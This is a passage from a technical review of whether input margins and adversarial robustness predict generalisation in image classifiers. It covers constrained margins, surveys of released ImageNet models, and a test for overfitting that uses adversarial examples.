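Input margins alone did fairly well in two of the three groups but were useless for the CIFAR-10 ResNets. The generalisation gaps in that group were all similar, which makes prediction harder, but margins from the four layers together reached 0.81. When Jiang and colleagues pooled all 756 networks, a single regression reached 0.93.

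These results don't establish that larger input margins go with smaller generalisation gaps, because a regression can use the shape of the distribution in any way that improves its predictions. For the convolutional networks, a larger median input margin lowered the predicted gap, while a larger upper quartile raised it. Jiang and colleagues also compared a network trained with a fifth of its labels wrong, which had 55.2% test accuracy, with one that had 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger hidden margins but slightly smaller input margins.

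The set-up may also have made prediction easier than it would be in practice. Jiang and colleagues produced some of the small generalisation gaps by regularising networks so heavily that they fitted their training data poorly, so the regression may partly have detected underfitting. They also trained each configuration two or three times. Unless they kept these repeats in the same group when they split the networks, many of the test networks had near-copies among those used to fit the regression.

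### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter test, set by a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned a single number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The 550 networks were divided into eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no task 3. Each task used one data set and one basic design, and its networks differed in settings such as depth, width, dropout and batch size. Two networks with the same architecture and regularisation could both reach 100% training accuracy and still differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy. Only tasks 6 to 9, which entrants never saw, counted towards the final result.

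The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information rather than Kendall's correlation, because a setting such as depth can affect both the measure and the gap. If deeper networks happened to generalise better in some task, a program that only counted layers would rank them well. The official score therefore sorts the networks into groups that share certain settings. It calculates how much information the program's ordering of two networks in a group gives about the ordering of their gaps, and keeps the lowest result over many ways of grouping. A program that only counts layers scores zero when the networks within each group have the same depth.

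The score runs from 0% to 100%, but good measures get low values. Even without the grouping, a measure that ordered 90% of pairs correctly would score about 53%, and one that ordered 75% correctly would score 19%. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that ordered every pair backwards would score 100%.

The winning entry combined a measure of how tightly each class clusters in the hidden layers with the network's accuracy on blends of training images. It scored 22.9% on the final four tasks.

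### Confining the search to directions in which the data vary

The tilted linear classifier from the discussion of boundary tilting shows why ordinary input margins might rank networks badly. Tilting its boundary cut the distance from 1 to about 0.1 without changing any predictions on real data, because the boundary moved closer only along x₂, which never varied in that data. A search for the boundary that moves only along x₁ still gives a distance of 1.

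Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, applied the same idea to the competition's networks, partly because of Stutz and colleagues' evidence that most adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They approximated the manifold with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They plotted the variance along each direction and kept only the first few, cutting off where the curve bends. This left between 3 and 8 directions, depending on the data set, with 5 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

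Their constrained margin comes from a modified version of DeepFool:

1. For each rival class, divide the correct class's lead in score by the length of the gradient of that lead, counting only the part of the gradient that lies in the chosen directions.
2. Pick the class with the smallest result and move a quarter of the way to its estimated boundary, staying within the chosen directions.
3. Reset any pixel that has left the range of values found in the data.
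4. Repeat until the scores stop getting closer to a tie or the distance almost stops changing, for at most 100 rounds.

The third step makes little difference to ordinary margins because the nearest boundary is so close. A constrained search has to go further, and without this step it can end at an image that could not exist. On task 8, leaving out this step lowered the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.47.

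Mouton and colleagues averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images for each network. The table shows Kendall's correlation between that average and test accuracy. It includes ordinary input margins estimated with a single linear step and with the full DeepFool search, and hidden margins estimated with a single linear step.

| Task | Data set | Input margin, one step | Input margin, DeepFool | Constrained input margin | Hidden margin, first layer |
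|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 2 | SVHN | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
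| 9 | CIFAR-10, with altered copies | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

An average of 0.24 means that ordinary input margins ordered about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with about 83% for constrained margins. The difference is larger on tasks 6 to 9, which Mouton and colleagues did not use to develop their method. On those tasks, constrained margins averaged 0.68, first-layer hidden margins 0.36 and ordinary input margins 0.06. Constrained margins also scored 27.0% on the competition's official metric for those four tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier result they knew of.

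If anything, the comparison favours hidden margins, because Mouton and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the layers and reported the best, which nobody could know in advance. Using the last layer instead of the first would have lowered the average from 0.51 to 0.35. Constrained margins require no choice of layers and no normalisation.

All these distances are estimated with linear approximations. The average correlation of 0.24 comes from taking one linear step, which depends only on the scores and slopes at the training image. DeepFool follows the network's curvature and should come closer to the true adversarial distance, yet it lowered the average correlation to 0.09 and made it negative on four tasks. The one-step estimate therefore seems to get some of its predictive power from how steep a network is at its training images rather than from how close the boundary is. For constrained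 margins, however, the more careful search raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.66.

Brau and colleagues found that DeepFool can overestimate the distance by a fifth or more. If the error were the same proportion for every network, the ranking would not change, but the error may vary between networks. Running a strong minimum-norm attack on all 550 networks would show whether true adversarial distances do better than 0.09.

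### What happens in other directions

If constrained margins work because they follow the main variation in the data, margins in directions with less variation should predict generalisation less well. Mouton and colleagues tested this on tasks 1 and 4 by measuring margins within sets of ten consecutive principal components, such as the 1st to 10th or the 100th to 109th. The correlation with test accuracy gradually fell as the components' variance decreased, and on task 1 it became negative.

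On task 4, the boundary also got much closer after the first few sets. Mouton and colleagues suggest that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack partly because of boundaries in the middle range, between about the 100th and 1,000th components. Beyond this range, DeepFool had trouble finding a boundary within the allowed pixel values, so the results are hard to interpret. When they instead gradually enlarged the search space to include every direction, the correlation fell towards that of ordinary margins.

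The nearest boundary therefore tends to lie in a direction that matters little for classifying real images, so its distance predicts accuracy on them poorly. The constrained margin, which is the distance along directions in which real images differ, is a better predictor. But an attacker who can change every pixel isn't limited to those directions, so a network could have large constrained margins and still be easy to fool.

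The decision boundary is also close to an image in many other directions, so one cannot simply exclude the nearest point as an isolated spike. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions too. Training method affected the distances much more than architecture or test accuracy did. This fits the weak correlations for ordinary margins, although Paiton and colleagues compared only a few networks.

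*Neural Expansion* tested the effect of its generalisation intervals, the distances to the boundary in chosen directions, by changing them directly. An added term in the training loss encouraged a network to classify perturbed training images either correctly, to widen the intervals, or incorrectly, to narrow them.

| Network | Training | Average interval | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | ordinary | 1.87 | 87.4% |
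| | widened | 1.94 | 89.0% |
| | narrowed | 1.50 | 75.2% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 2.01 | 85.3% |
| | widened | 2.04 | 86.4% |
| | narrowed | 1.49 | 77.9% |

The paper interprets this as support for a causal link. But teaching a network to misclassify images that resemble its training data would probably lower accuracy regardless of the intervals, and training on correctly labelled variants is a form of data augmentation. The widened networks improved by less than two points, and both baselines are weak for these data sets.

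### Where constrained margins fail

Constrained margins did worst on task 5, with a correlation of 0.23, and both ordinary one-step margins and first-layer hidden margins did better there. The networks in task 5 had the same design and data as those in task 4, where the correlation was 0.67, but lacked batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training. Using more components raised the correlation on task 5, but only to 0.4 at most, with 270 components. Mouton and colleagues could not trace the failure to any single setting. Since the data were the same in both tasks, a poor approximation of the data manifold can't be the whole explanation.

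Differences in depth caused a more systematic problem. In task 1, margin and accuracy were clearly related among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relation differed between the two groups. A margin that indicates good generalisation in a shallow network may therefore not indicate it in a deep one. The same pattern appeared to some degree in tasks 2, 4, 6 and 9. In such tasks, a practitioner could safely use constrained margins to choose a dropout rate for a fixed design, but not to choose between designs of different depth.

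Mouton and colleagues also note that no network combined a large constrained margin with very poor generalisation, or a small one with very good generalisation. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation in task 5 was 0.23, which means that nearly 40% of the pairs of networks were in the wrong order.

All the networks in this work were small. To limit the computation needed, Mouton restricted the later thesis to tiny images and networks of at most about a dozen layers, and excluded ResNets. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 would be an informative test because they were the group for which input margins failed almost completely in Jiang and colleagues' study.

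Results for other properties of the decision boundary also depend on the setting. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measured how much boundary lies near the data in fully connected networks trained with different amounts of dropout. The networks that generalised best were often at a turning point in this volume, but the relation changed with the data set and the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

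### Are such measures fragile?

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that a minor change in training can change the measure greatly while barely affecting test error. One is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. When they trained ResNet-50, a large image network, on Fashion-MNIST using the optimiser SGD with momentum, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell as they added data. When they used the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million.

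They propose three checks for any new measure: whether it stays stable when the optimiser or learning rate changes, whether it stops changing once the network has fitted its training data, and whether it reflects how difficult the data are. One widely trusted measure failed the last check, giving almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Louis tested an "inverse margin" based on the output margin, the lead in score, but did not test input margins. The inverse margin was steadier than the path norm. During training, it fell quickly and then levelled off under both optimisers. But as the training set grew, its curve sometimes had bumps or plateaus that depended on the optimiser or learning rate and did not appear in the accuracy curve.

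Many modern networks compute the same function when all their weights are multiplied by a constant, which is one reason measures based on weight size are fragile. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce networks that make identical predictions at every step even though their weights differ enormously in size. A measure based on weight size gives these networks very different values, but their input margins are the same because an input margin depends only on where a network's decisions change.

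Input margins can still rank networks wrongly when two networks have similar accuracy but different decision boundaries. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, mild adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by less than three points but made the network far more robust. If such a network were added to one of the competition's tasks, ranking by ordinary margins would probably put it first, ahead of more accurate networks. Adversarial training is not a minor change, but the example shows that a network's distances can grow a lot while its accuracy falls slightly.

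Constrained margins have passed only part of the proposed audit. The competition varied learning rates in several tasks, but it did not list the optimiser among the settings it varied within a task, and it never compared networks across data sets. Another useful check would be to train many networks to the same test error and measure how much their constrained margins differ. Zhang and Louis define a score for this kind of spread.

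### Sharpness and complexity as rival predictors

Other researchers look for predictors of generalisation in the weights instead of the input. Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, so it resembles adversarial vulnerability, but to changes in the weights rather than the image. Complexity measures how large or flexible the learned function is. Earlier formulas that combined the two into one number reached rank correlations of only about 0.36 to 0.40 in a large comparison.

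Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, kept sharpness and complexity separate. They considered only pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. Random guessing would make this contradiction rate about 50%. They tried 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures.

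One of the best combinations measured sharpness by adding random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and complexity by the overall size of the network's output scores. Its contradiction rate was between 1.5% and 3.4% for four groups of CIFAR-10 networks, and between 2.1% and 6.6% when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks with different architectures, optimisers or data sets. However, it rose to 31.3% for Wide ResNets without batch normalisation, for which none of the 16 combinations worked well.

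These rates can't be compared directly with the 17% of pairs that constrained margins put in the wrong order. Cheng and colleagues make no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex, while a single measure orders every pair. They also define the generalisation gap by loss instead of accuracy. Multiplying a network's output scores by ten changes no decision, but it makes the loss on misclassified images roughly ten times as large. The size of the output scores may therefore predict the gap in loss partly because it reflects overconfidence, which doesn't affect accuracy or adversarial distance.

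Cheng and colleagues did not test input margins either, but one of their results is relevant to them. Sharpness predicted generalisation much better when they measured it with large changes to the weights. For ResNets without batch normalisation, with the size of the weights as the complexity measure, the contradiction rate was 49.5% for infinitesimal changes and 3.4% for large ones. Ordinary adversarial distance similarly describes only a tiny neighbourhood around each image, while constrained margins reach much further. The scale of the search, as well as its direction, may therefore explain some of their advantage. Comparing constrained margins with equally long searches in random directions would help to separate the two explanations.

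Second, two measures together can predict generalisation when one alone fails. Constrained margins ranked networks of equal depth well but misranked networks of different depths, so adding a measure of complexity might correct the error. None of these studies tried this, and success on a few groups of networks would not guarantee success on others. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested a classical statistical criterion on more than 5,000 networks. The criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap in networks with so many parameters that training barely changes how they respond to small adjustments of their weights, but the correlation disappeared in other networks.

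## Surveys of publicly released image models

Surveys of released models apply the same tests to networks that other people trained, many of them in everyday use. This is close to the situation of a practitioner who has downloaded a model and wonders what to infer from its robustness. Studies of predicting generalisation instead used hundreds of small networks trained for the purpose, with every setting recorded. The surveys below compare robustness with test accuracy and with accuracy on damaged or unfamiliar images, but none measures the generalisation gap.

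The main difficulty is confounding. Two released models may differ in architecture, training data and training recipe, and each of these can affect both robustness and accuracy. If newer architectures are both more accurate and harder to attack, robustness and accuracy will be positively correlated across the surveyed models, even if making any one architecture more robust always lowers its accuracy.

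Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, also note that a correlation found among adversarially trained models can weaken or reverse among other models, and that researchers often copy published scores from tests that prepared their images differently. They therefore ran all their tests on one system, using 48 networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture and differ only in training. *RobustART* (2021) instead compares different architectures under aligned training settings. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, object that aligned settings produce weaker models than the best released ones.

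### The 2018 survey

An early and influential survey, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, measured distance itself. It covered 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, with accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. For each correctly classified image in a sample of 1,000, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that would move it into a randomly chosen class. They found that more accurate networks had smaller distances, and summarised the relation for L-infinity as

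distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

The calculated distance is about 0.038 for AlexNet, which has an error rate of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network, which has an error rate of 17.3%. Halving the error rate lowers this distance by 0.02.

However, the researchers fitted this line to only six of the 18 networks, those that no other network beat on both accuracy and distance (the Pareto frontier). Of any two networks on the frontier, the more accurate one must have the smaller distance, or it would beat the other on both. The line would therefore slope downwards even if accuracy and distance were unrelated across the 18 networks, so only its logarithmic shape is a finding.

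The networks off the frontier fit the trade-off less well. AlexNet and a small version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, had similar accuracies (56.9% and 59.1%), but AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks and the MobileNet was among the most vulnerable. Networks from the same family had similar distances regardless of size. In the ResNet and Inception families, the deeper networks were more accurate and had slightly larger L-infinity distances, the opposite of the overall trend.

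The survey left out misclassified images, so it tested the more accurate networks on harder images, which might lie closer to the decision boundary. This bias does not explain the trend, which was the same on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

### 326 models and nine qualities

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness and the number of parameters. To calculate the adversarial robustness score, they attack each model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, both with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They divide the accuracy under each attack by the accuracy on clean images, then take the geometric mean of the two ratios. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on clean images, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD scores √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25. The score measures robustness at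 a single perturbation size, not a distance.

The corruption score is accuracy on images with damage such as noise, blur or compression, divided by accuracy on clean images. The domain score is the same ratio for five sets of images in other styles: artistic renditions, sketches, stylised photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes.

The table shows Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's, compares rankings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two qualities were unrelated.

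| Qualities compared | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and adversarial score | 0.44 | below 0.01 |
| Accuracy and corruption score | 0.62 | below 0.01 |
| Accuracy and domain score | 0.35 | below 0.01 |
| Corruption score and domain score | 0.80 | below 0.01 |
| Adversarial score and corruption score | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial score and domain score | −0.08 | 0.15 |

Models that performed well on corrupted images usually performed well on images in other styles too, but the adversarial score did not predict either. The p-values are approximate because many of the 326 models are closely related and so are not independent observations.

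Hesse and colleagues see the correlation of 0.44 as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. But that trade-off concerns the effect of training a network to be robust, and only about a dozen of the 326 models had adversarial training, so the correlation mainly reflects differences among models not trained for robustness.

### Comparing matched models

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models matched as closely as possible except for one aspect of their training or design, which removes much of the confounding. The last column shows the results of the adversarial test when repeated with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench ranking.

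| Change (models per group) | Accuracy | Adversarial score | Corruption score | Domain score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (11) | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Long training recipe, A1 (19) | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Larger training set, transformers (16) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
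| Self-supervised pre-training (25) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Vision-language training (24) | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by eight points, so the trade-off reappears once the models are matched. Its effects on the corruption and domain scores were too small to distinguish from chance.

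The third row concerns transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Training them on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, instead of the usual ImageNet improved every measure except the adversarial score, which fell from 0.21 to 0.17. More data normally reduces overfitting, so the adversarial score should have risen if small distances were a sign of overfitting. The evidence is weak because the fall was significant only at p < 0.2, a lenient threshold. The score hardly changed for convolutional networks, the older type.

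### A long training recipe and signs of gradient masking

The A1 recipe trains a network for 600 epochs with heavy data augmentation and a modern optimiser. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it moves the decision boundary away from the data but encourages overfitting to the training distribution. If they are right, A1 networks have large adversarial perturbation distances but generalise poorly to other kinds of images, the reverse of what the overfitting account predicts. There are reasons to doubt both that A1 moves the boundary away from the data and that it encourages overfitting.

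The evidence for larger distances mostly disappears under AutoAttack, where the recipe raised the score by only 0.02, compared with 0.35 under FGSM and PGD. Hesse and colleagues probably ran AutoAttack with smaller perturbations, which would have made it easier to withstand, because adversarially trained networks scored higher against it (0.68) than against the two simpler attacks (0.52), even though it is the stronger method.

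Gradient masking would be expected to produce this pattern, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks needs no gradients and masking is therefore less likely to defeat it. Ten steps of PGD may also have been too few. Either way, most A1 networks seem to have adversarial examples that the simpler attacks missed. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the published robustness figures it checked, so this kind of overestimate is common.

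Hesse and colleagues say that almost all of their conclusions stay the same under AutoAttack. Most effects do keep their direction, but their sizes change. The researchers preferred the simpler attacks partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which made those models hard to tell apart. Using smaller perturbations or measuring perturbation distance would have separated the models without relying on an attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

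The evidence for poor generalisation is also questionable. A corruption score of 0.06 means that a network with 80% clean accuracy classifies only about 5% of corrupted images correctly, whereas AlexNet classifies about 19% correctly.

Some models trained without A1 have equally strange scores. Three RegNet-Y networks of different sizes all have clean accuracies of 79% or 80%. The smallest and largest have corruption scores of 0.55 and 0.57, but the middle one scores 0.02, which its size can't explain. The middle network may have had a different training recipe, or the test may have presented corrupted images in a format that didn't suit it, which is the kind of inconsistency Gavrikov and Keuper warn about. The fall from 0.50 to 0.06 therefore needs an independent check before anyone treats it as an effect of long training.

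### How the choice of models changes the correlation

Hesse and colleagues also tried a smaller pool of models, similar to the one Liu and colleagues used. In that pool, the adversarial score correlated with the corruption score at 0.65 and with the domain score at 0.69. In the full pool, both correlations were close to zero.

The smaller pool ranges from old VGG networks to recent designs such as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. In a pool this varied, newer networks tend to do better on every measure. Hesse and colleagues' scores for the first five networks in the table below show this pattern. The last two are A1 networks.

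| Network | Adversarial score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger training set | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, A1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-152, A1 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The two scores rank the first five networks identically, so Kendall's correlation is 1. Adding the two A1 networks creates ten pairs that the scores rank in opposite orders and one that they rank in the same order, so the correlation falls to (11 − 10)/21 = 0.05. The full pool contains 57 networks trained with A1 or one of its two shorter versions.

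Results for subgroups fit this explanation. Among transformers, the adversarial score was positively correlated with the corruption and domain scores. Among convolutional networks, it was negatively correlated with both only for those trained on the usual ImageNet, which include the A1 networks. The near-zero correlation in the full pool therefore combines positive and negative correlations from different groups.

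Hesse and colleagues conclude that small pools of models are misleading and that surveys should include as many models as possible. But a large pool can also mislead if many of its models come from one recipe, especially if those models' scores are doubtful. Hesse and colleagues did not report the correlation without the A1 family, which would show how much the result depends on that family.

All the networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey have the same architecture, so differences between old and new designs cannot explain its results. Accuracy under PGD was unrelated to results on most of the other tests, although most of those tests were positively correlated with one another. This supports the view that adversarial robustness is a poor guide to other kinds of robustness. With only 48 networks, however, the survey could have missed a weak correlation.

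### Different kinds of unfamiliar images

Liu and colleagues surveyed 55 ImageNet models, using a binary search to find the smallest perturbation that fooled each model on each image. Their main conclusion is that, within a given architecture, adversarial robustness trades off against robustness to natural changes, although Hesse and colleagues cite them as having found a positive correlation between adversarial robustness and the other two kinds of robustness.

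The effect of adversarial training on ConvNeXt-B's accuracy depended on the type of image. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1% on clean photographs, from 26.3% to 16.5% on photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and from 36.6% to 12.2% on photographs selected for being hard to classify. But it rose from 51.3% to 56.8% on art and cartoons, and from 38.2% to 43.6% on sketches.

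A likely reason is that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. When Hesse and colleagues tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 29% to 72%. A sketch preserves an object's shape but removes most of its texture. All five sets in their domain score involve changes of style, which would explain why adversarial training didn't lower that score. Dividing by clean accuracy also raises the scores of adversarially trained networks relative to others, because their clean accuracy is lower.

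"Accuracy on other domains" can therefore rise or fall with adversarial robustness, depending on which domains a survey includes.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to match images with text, so they can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without training on ImageNet labels. In the matched comparison, their domain score was 1.00, meaning they were about as accurate on sketches and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs. Their adversarial score was only 0.10, or 0.01 under AutoAttack.

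One version of MobileCLIP, a compact model of this kind, is an extreme example. Its clean accuracy is 77%, and it keeps about four-fifths of that on corrupted images. Its domain score is 1.10, which means it does slightly better on other styles than on photographs, but its adversarial score is only 0.01. This combination is evidence against treating easy adversarial examples as a sign of overfitting, since an overfitted model would be expected to do badly on unfamiliar images.

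However, sketches and paintings may be familiar to such a model, because the large collections of images and text used to train it probably include many of them. Hesse and colleagues agree that this contributes to the high domain scores, but doubt that it fully explains them. Vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for unadjusted accuracy on the five sets, ahead of other models with similarly large training sets.

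Vision-language models can also be made much more robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used adversarial training from the start on web-scale data, whereas earlier work had only fine-tuned a finished CLIP model. They report that their models were about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the best previous models, and better than the baselines at recognising images without task-specific training. The low adversarial scores of released vision-language models therefore owe much to how they were trained, and are not inevitable for models that learn from images and text.

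## A statistical test for overfitting built from adversarial examples

Researchers have tuned and compared models on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images since 2012, so some of the published accuracy may come from test-set overfitting. The surveys of ImageNet models don't account for this. Researchers can check for overfitting by collecting new test images, but even a carefully collected set may be harder than the old one, and then nobody can tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from overfitting or from the harder images.

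Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, propose a check that needs no new data. They perturb the test images to fool the model, then use the perturbed images to estimate the model's ordinary error rate rather than its error rate under attack. They test the hypothesis that the model and the test set are independent, meaning that nobody used these images to train, tune or choose the model. If so, the new estimate and the ordinary test error should differ only by chance, and a larger difference is evidence of overfitting.

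### From adversarial examples to ordinary error

The method needs a rule for perturbing images, which Werpachowski and colleagues call an adversarial example generator. For images, it has to meet three conditions:

1. It never changes an image's true class.
2. It leaves an image alone if the model already misclassifies it.
3. It produces images that are as likely to occur in the data as the originals.

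Requiring equal likelihood rules out most attacks. An FGSM perturbation usually leaves the data manifold, and nobody can calculate how likely the resulting image is. The researchers therefore shift the whole image by a few pixels, because a photograph framed slightly further to the left is about as likely as the original.

Shifting images towards errors makes errors more common, so each error has to count for less. Suppose the generator moves n other images onto a misclassified image x. The image x stays where it is, and all n + 1 images are equally likely, so x is now n + 1 times as common as before. Its weight is therefore

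h(x) = 1 / (1 + n)

The estimated error rate is the total weight of the images misclassified after the perturbation, divided by the number of test images. Here n is the number of shifted images that the generator would move onto x, whether or not they are in the test set. It can be found by trying all the shifts.

For a model independent of the test set, this estimate is unbiased, because the weights exactly cancel the increase in errors. It also varies less from one test set to another than the ordinary test error, because it uses images close to an error as well as the errors.

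### An example with eight images

Suppose the data consist of eight equally likely images, A to H, all of the same object and each shifted by one pixel from the one before. A model misclassifies only D, so its true error rate is 1/8. A generator that can shift an image by one pixel turns C and E into D and leaves the other images unchanged. D now has a probability of 3/8 and a weight of 1/3, so the weighted error rate is 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8, the same as the true error rate.

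A test set contains only some of the images. The table shows two test sets of four.

| Test set | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Weighted estimate | Weighted minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, G | 25% | 50% | 16.7% | −8.3 points |
| A, C, E, G | 0% | 50% | 16.7% | +16.7 points |

In a random test set, each image has a 1/8 chance of being D, which contributes 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 to the difference, and a 2/8 chance of being C or E, which contributes +1/3. On average, these contributions cancel. But if a researcher has tried many models on A, C, E and G and kept this one because it made no errors, the test set doesn't include D to offset the contributions from C and E, so the difference is positive.

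The method compares the number of errors in the test set with the number of images that are a short shift away from an error. A brittle model has many such images, but the weights account for them, so brittleness alone does not produce a difference. Overfitting produces a difference only if the model has become more accurate on the test images than on their shifted copies. If the model has also learned to classify the copies correctly, the method can miss the overfitting.

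### The paired test

Some difference will arise by chance, so the researchers need a threshold. For each image, they subtract the ordinary error (1 or 0) from the weighted error after perturbation. With m images, they reject independence if the average T of these differences satisfies

|T| > √( 2σ² ln(3/δ) / m ) + 3U ln(3/δ) / m

Here σ² is the variance of the differences, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. U is the width of the range of possible differences, which is 1.5 for shifts. The p-value is the smallest δ at which the test rejects independence, capped at 1.

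Pairing the two errors image by image makes the test more sensitive. A test set with unusually hard images raises both error estimates, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared variation.

In the example, four images are far too few. At δ = 0.05, the second term of the threshold alone is about 4.6, while T is 0.167. About 150 images in the same proportions as A, C, E and G would be enough.

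The threshold is conservative because it comes from a bound that holds for any distribution of differences. When a model is independent of the data, the p-value is usually close to 1 rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. A high p-value is therefore expected both when there is no overfitting and when the overfitting is too slight for the test to detect.

### A check on artificial data

Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on points with 500 features, where they could calculate the weights exactly. Only the first feature determined the class, and the other 499 were noise with a standard deviation of about 22.

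They trained a linear classifier on 500 points and tested it on 10,000 separate ones. Over 100 repetitions, the average p-value was very close to 1, as it should be.

They then created an extreme case of overfitting. A heavy penalty stopped the classifier from using the first feature, and half of the 1,000 test points were also training points. The classifier got every training point right by fitting noise, but its true error rate was about 50%. With perturbations of L2 size 10 to 50, the test rejected independence with almost 100% confidence.

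Perturbations outside that range did not work. Very small ones change few decisions, so the two error estimates are nearly equal. Very large ones move points to places where data almost never occur, so the weights are close to zero. The weighted estimate was also lower than the true error rate, so the method can detect an unreliable test score but does not give the correct one.

Averaging each point's difference over several independently trained models made the test more sensitive. At a perturbation size of 6, the p-value for a single model averaged 0.60, but averaging over 100 models lowered it to 0.12. This version tests whether an architecture and its training recipe are overfitted, so it can't detect overfitting that comes from choosing a lucky random seed.

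### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs are normally prepared for VGG16 by scaling the shorter side to 256 pixels and cropping to the central 224 by 224. This leaves 16 spare pixels on each side, so the researchers could shift an image by moving the crop. They allowed shifts of up to 5 pixels in each direction, which gives 120 possibilities. Calculating a weight can require looking 15 pixels away: 5 to reach the adversarial example, 5 more to reach another image that the generator might move onto it, and 5 more to check where the generator would send that image.

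When several shifts fool the model, one version of the generator selects the shortest, and another selects the shift that produces the most confident error, meaning the largest lead of a wrong class over the correct one.

| Images | Model | Generator | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,271,167 training images | VGG16 | most confident error | 0.000006 |
| 1,271,167 training images | VGG16 | shortest shift | no overfitting detected |
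| 50,000 test images | VGG16 | most confident error | 0.96 |
| 50,000 test images | ResNet-50, average of 120 training runs | not specified | 1 |

The first row is a check that the method works on real photographs. VGG16 obviously depends on its training images, and the test detected this with 99.9994% confidence.

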